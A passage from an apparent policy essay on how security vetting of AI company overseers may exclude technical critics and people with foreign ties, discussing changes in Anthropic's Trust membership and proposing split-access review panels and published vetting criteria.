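Because the filters overlap, they exclude fewer people in total, but relaxing any one of them also lets fewer people back in. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, is an example. She grew up in Australia and spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI. She had worked for Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Moskovitz, later invested in Anthropic. While on the board, she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Sam Altman objected to it. Nothing suggests that she was a security risk, but she could fail crude versions of three of the five filters, and relaxing only one wouldn't let her in.

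### Former officials on Anthropic's Trust

Vetting could favour former officials over technical critics. Someone who has held a clearance is used to declaring foreign contacts, has probably kept their finances tidy, and has a reputation for discretion. An independent safety researcher may own shares, receive money from an unusual donor, and have posted blunt opinions online for ten years, any of which could count against them.

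The membership of Anthropic's Trust appears to fit this idea. The five founding trustees in 2023 were Jason Matheny, a former White House official who ran RAND; Paul Christiano, a technical AI safety researcher; and three people who ran non-profits, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson. Only Shah remains. The Trust has since appointed Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, none of whom made a career in AI safety research. The first three had all worked in government, and Stubbs advises the government as a member of JASON, according to Kahn.

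There is no public evidence that vetting played a part in the change in trustees, and there are several other explanations. Christiano left for a government job. Bahl and Robinson had reached the end of their terms, according to Anthropic (2026). The number of charity leaders has changed most, from three of five trustees to one of four, and charity leaders have no obvious reason to do badly in a security check.

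The Trust may also have wanted different expertise. When it appointed Cuéllar, Shah said that AI was becoming a factor in competition between countries and that the Trust needed leaders who understood this. A company preparing for a huge stock-market listing might welcome a former head of the Federal Reserve. The ban on holding Anthropic shares rules out many technical people before anyone checks their background. Some critics may have turned down an invitation.

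Stubbs's case is another reason for caution. Although he isn't an AI safety researcher, he is a scientist who can read a technical report. He also had a reputation for following evidence, in Daniela Amodei's words, "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom".

Four appointments are also too few to establish a pattern. If half of all suitable candidates were former officials and the Trust chose at random, at least three of the four would be former officials about 31% of the time (5 ÷ 16). To test the idea properly, outsiders would need to know whom the Trust considered, whom it rejected and why.

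### Ways to exclude fewer people

Judging people by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality would help the most. The same approach works for the other filters if the company looks at the size of a shareholding or the terms of a grant. If this halved the share of people each independent filter excluded, including the one for cost and delay, about 105 of the 200 experts would remain instead of 49.

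A clumsy screener could still treat phone calls like Professor Zhao's as a reason to refuse someone. The company should therefore compare its refusal rates for people with relatives in China and people with similar ties elsewhere, and have someone outside the security office examine any large gap.

A panel can include people who shouldn't see everything if its members have different levels of access. For example, two members of a five-person panel could read the full results while the other three read a version without the dangerous details. An expert with shares in a rival could help design the tests, and a public critic could question the methods without signing away the right to speak about the company. All five would discuss the conclusions, and any of them could publish a dissent.

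The two members with full access could end up making the real decisions, so the other three should be able to send them written questions and get written answers. The company should also check who ends up with less access. If it is always the members born in China, they are still being excluded, even though they have seats on the panel. Split access also works better for a review panel than for a board of trustees, whose members need roughly equal information to vote.

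Published criteria would mainly help people who now rule themselves out. In August 2026, senators asked the Trump administration to explain the public process and standards it uses to restrict foreign nationals' access to AI models, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). AI companies could publish their own process and standards for vetting overseers without waiting for the government. Clear rules on what to declare would also help candidates avoid a dispute like Gang Chen's.

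Honest candidates have more to learn from published criteria than spies do, especially if the company also lists what won't disqualify anyone by itself, such as parents in China, an old job at a rival or a rude article about its chief executive. Security officers may object that the criteria teach a spy what to hide, but the government has published its clearance guidelines for years, and a competent intelligence service can already guess that a company will ask about foreign money. The company should also say who pays for the security assessment.
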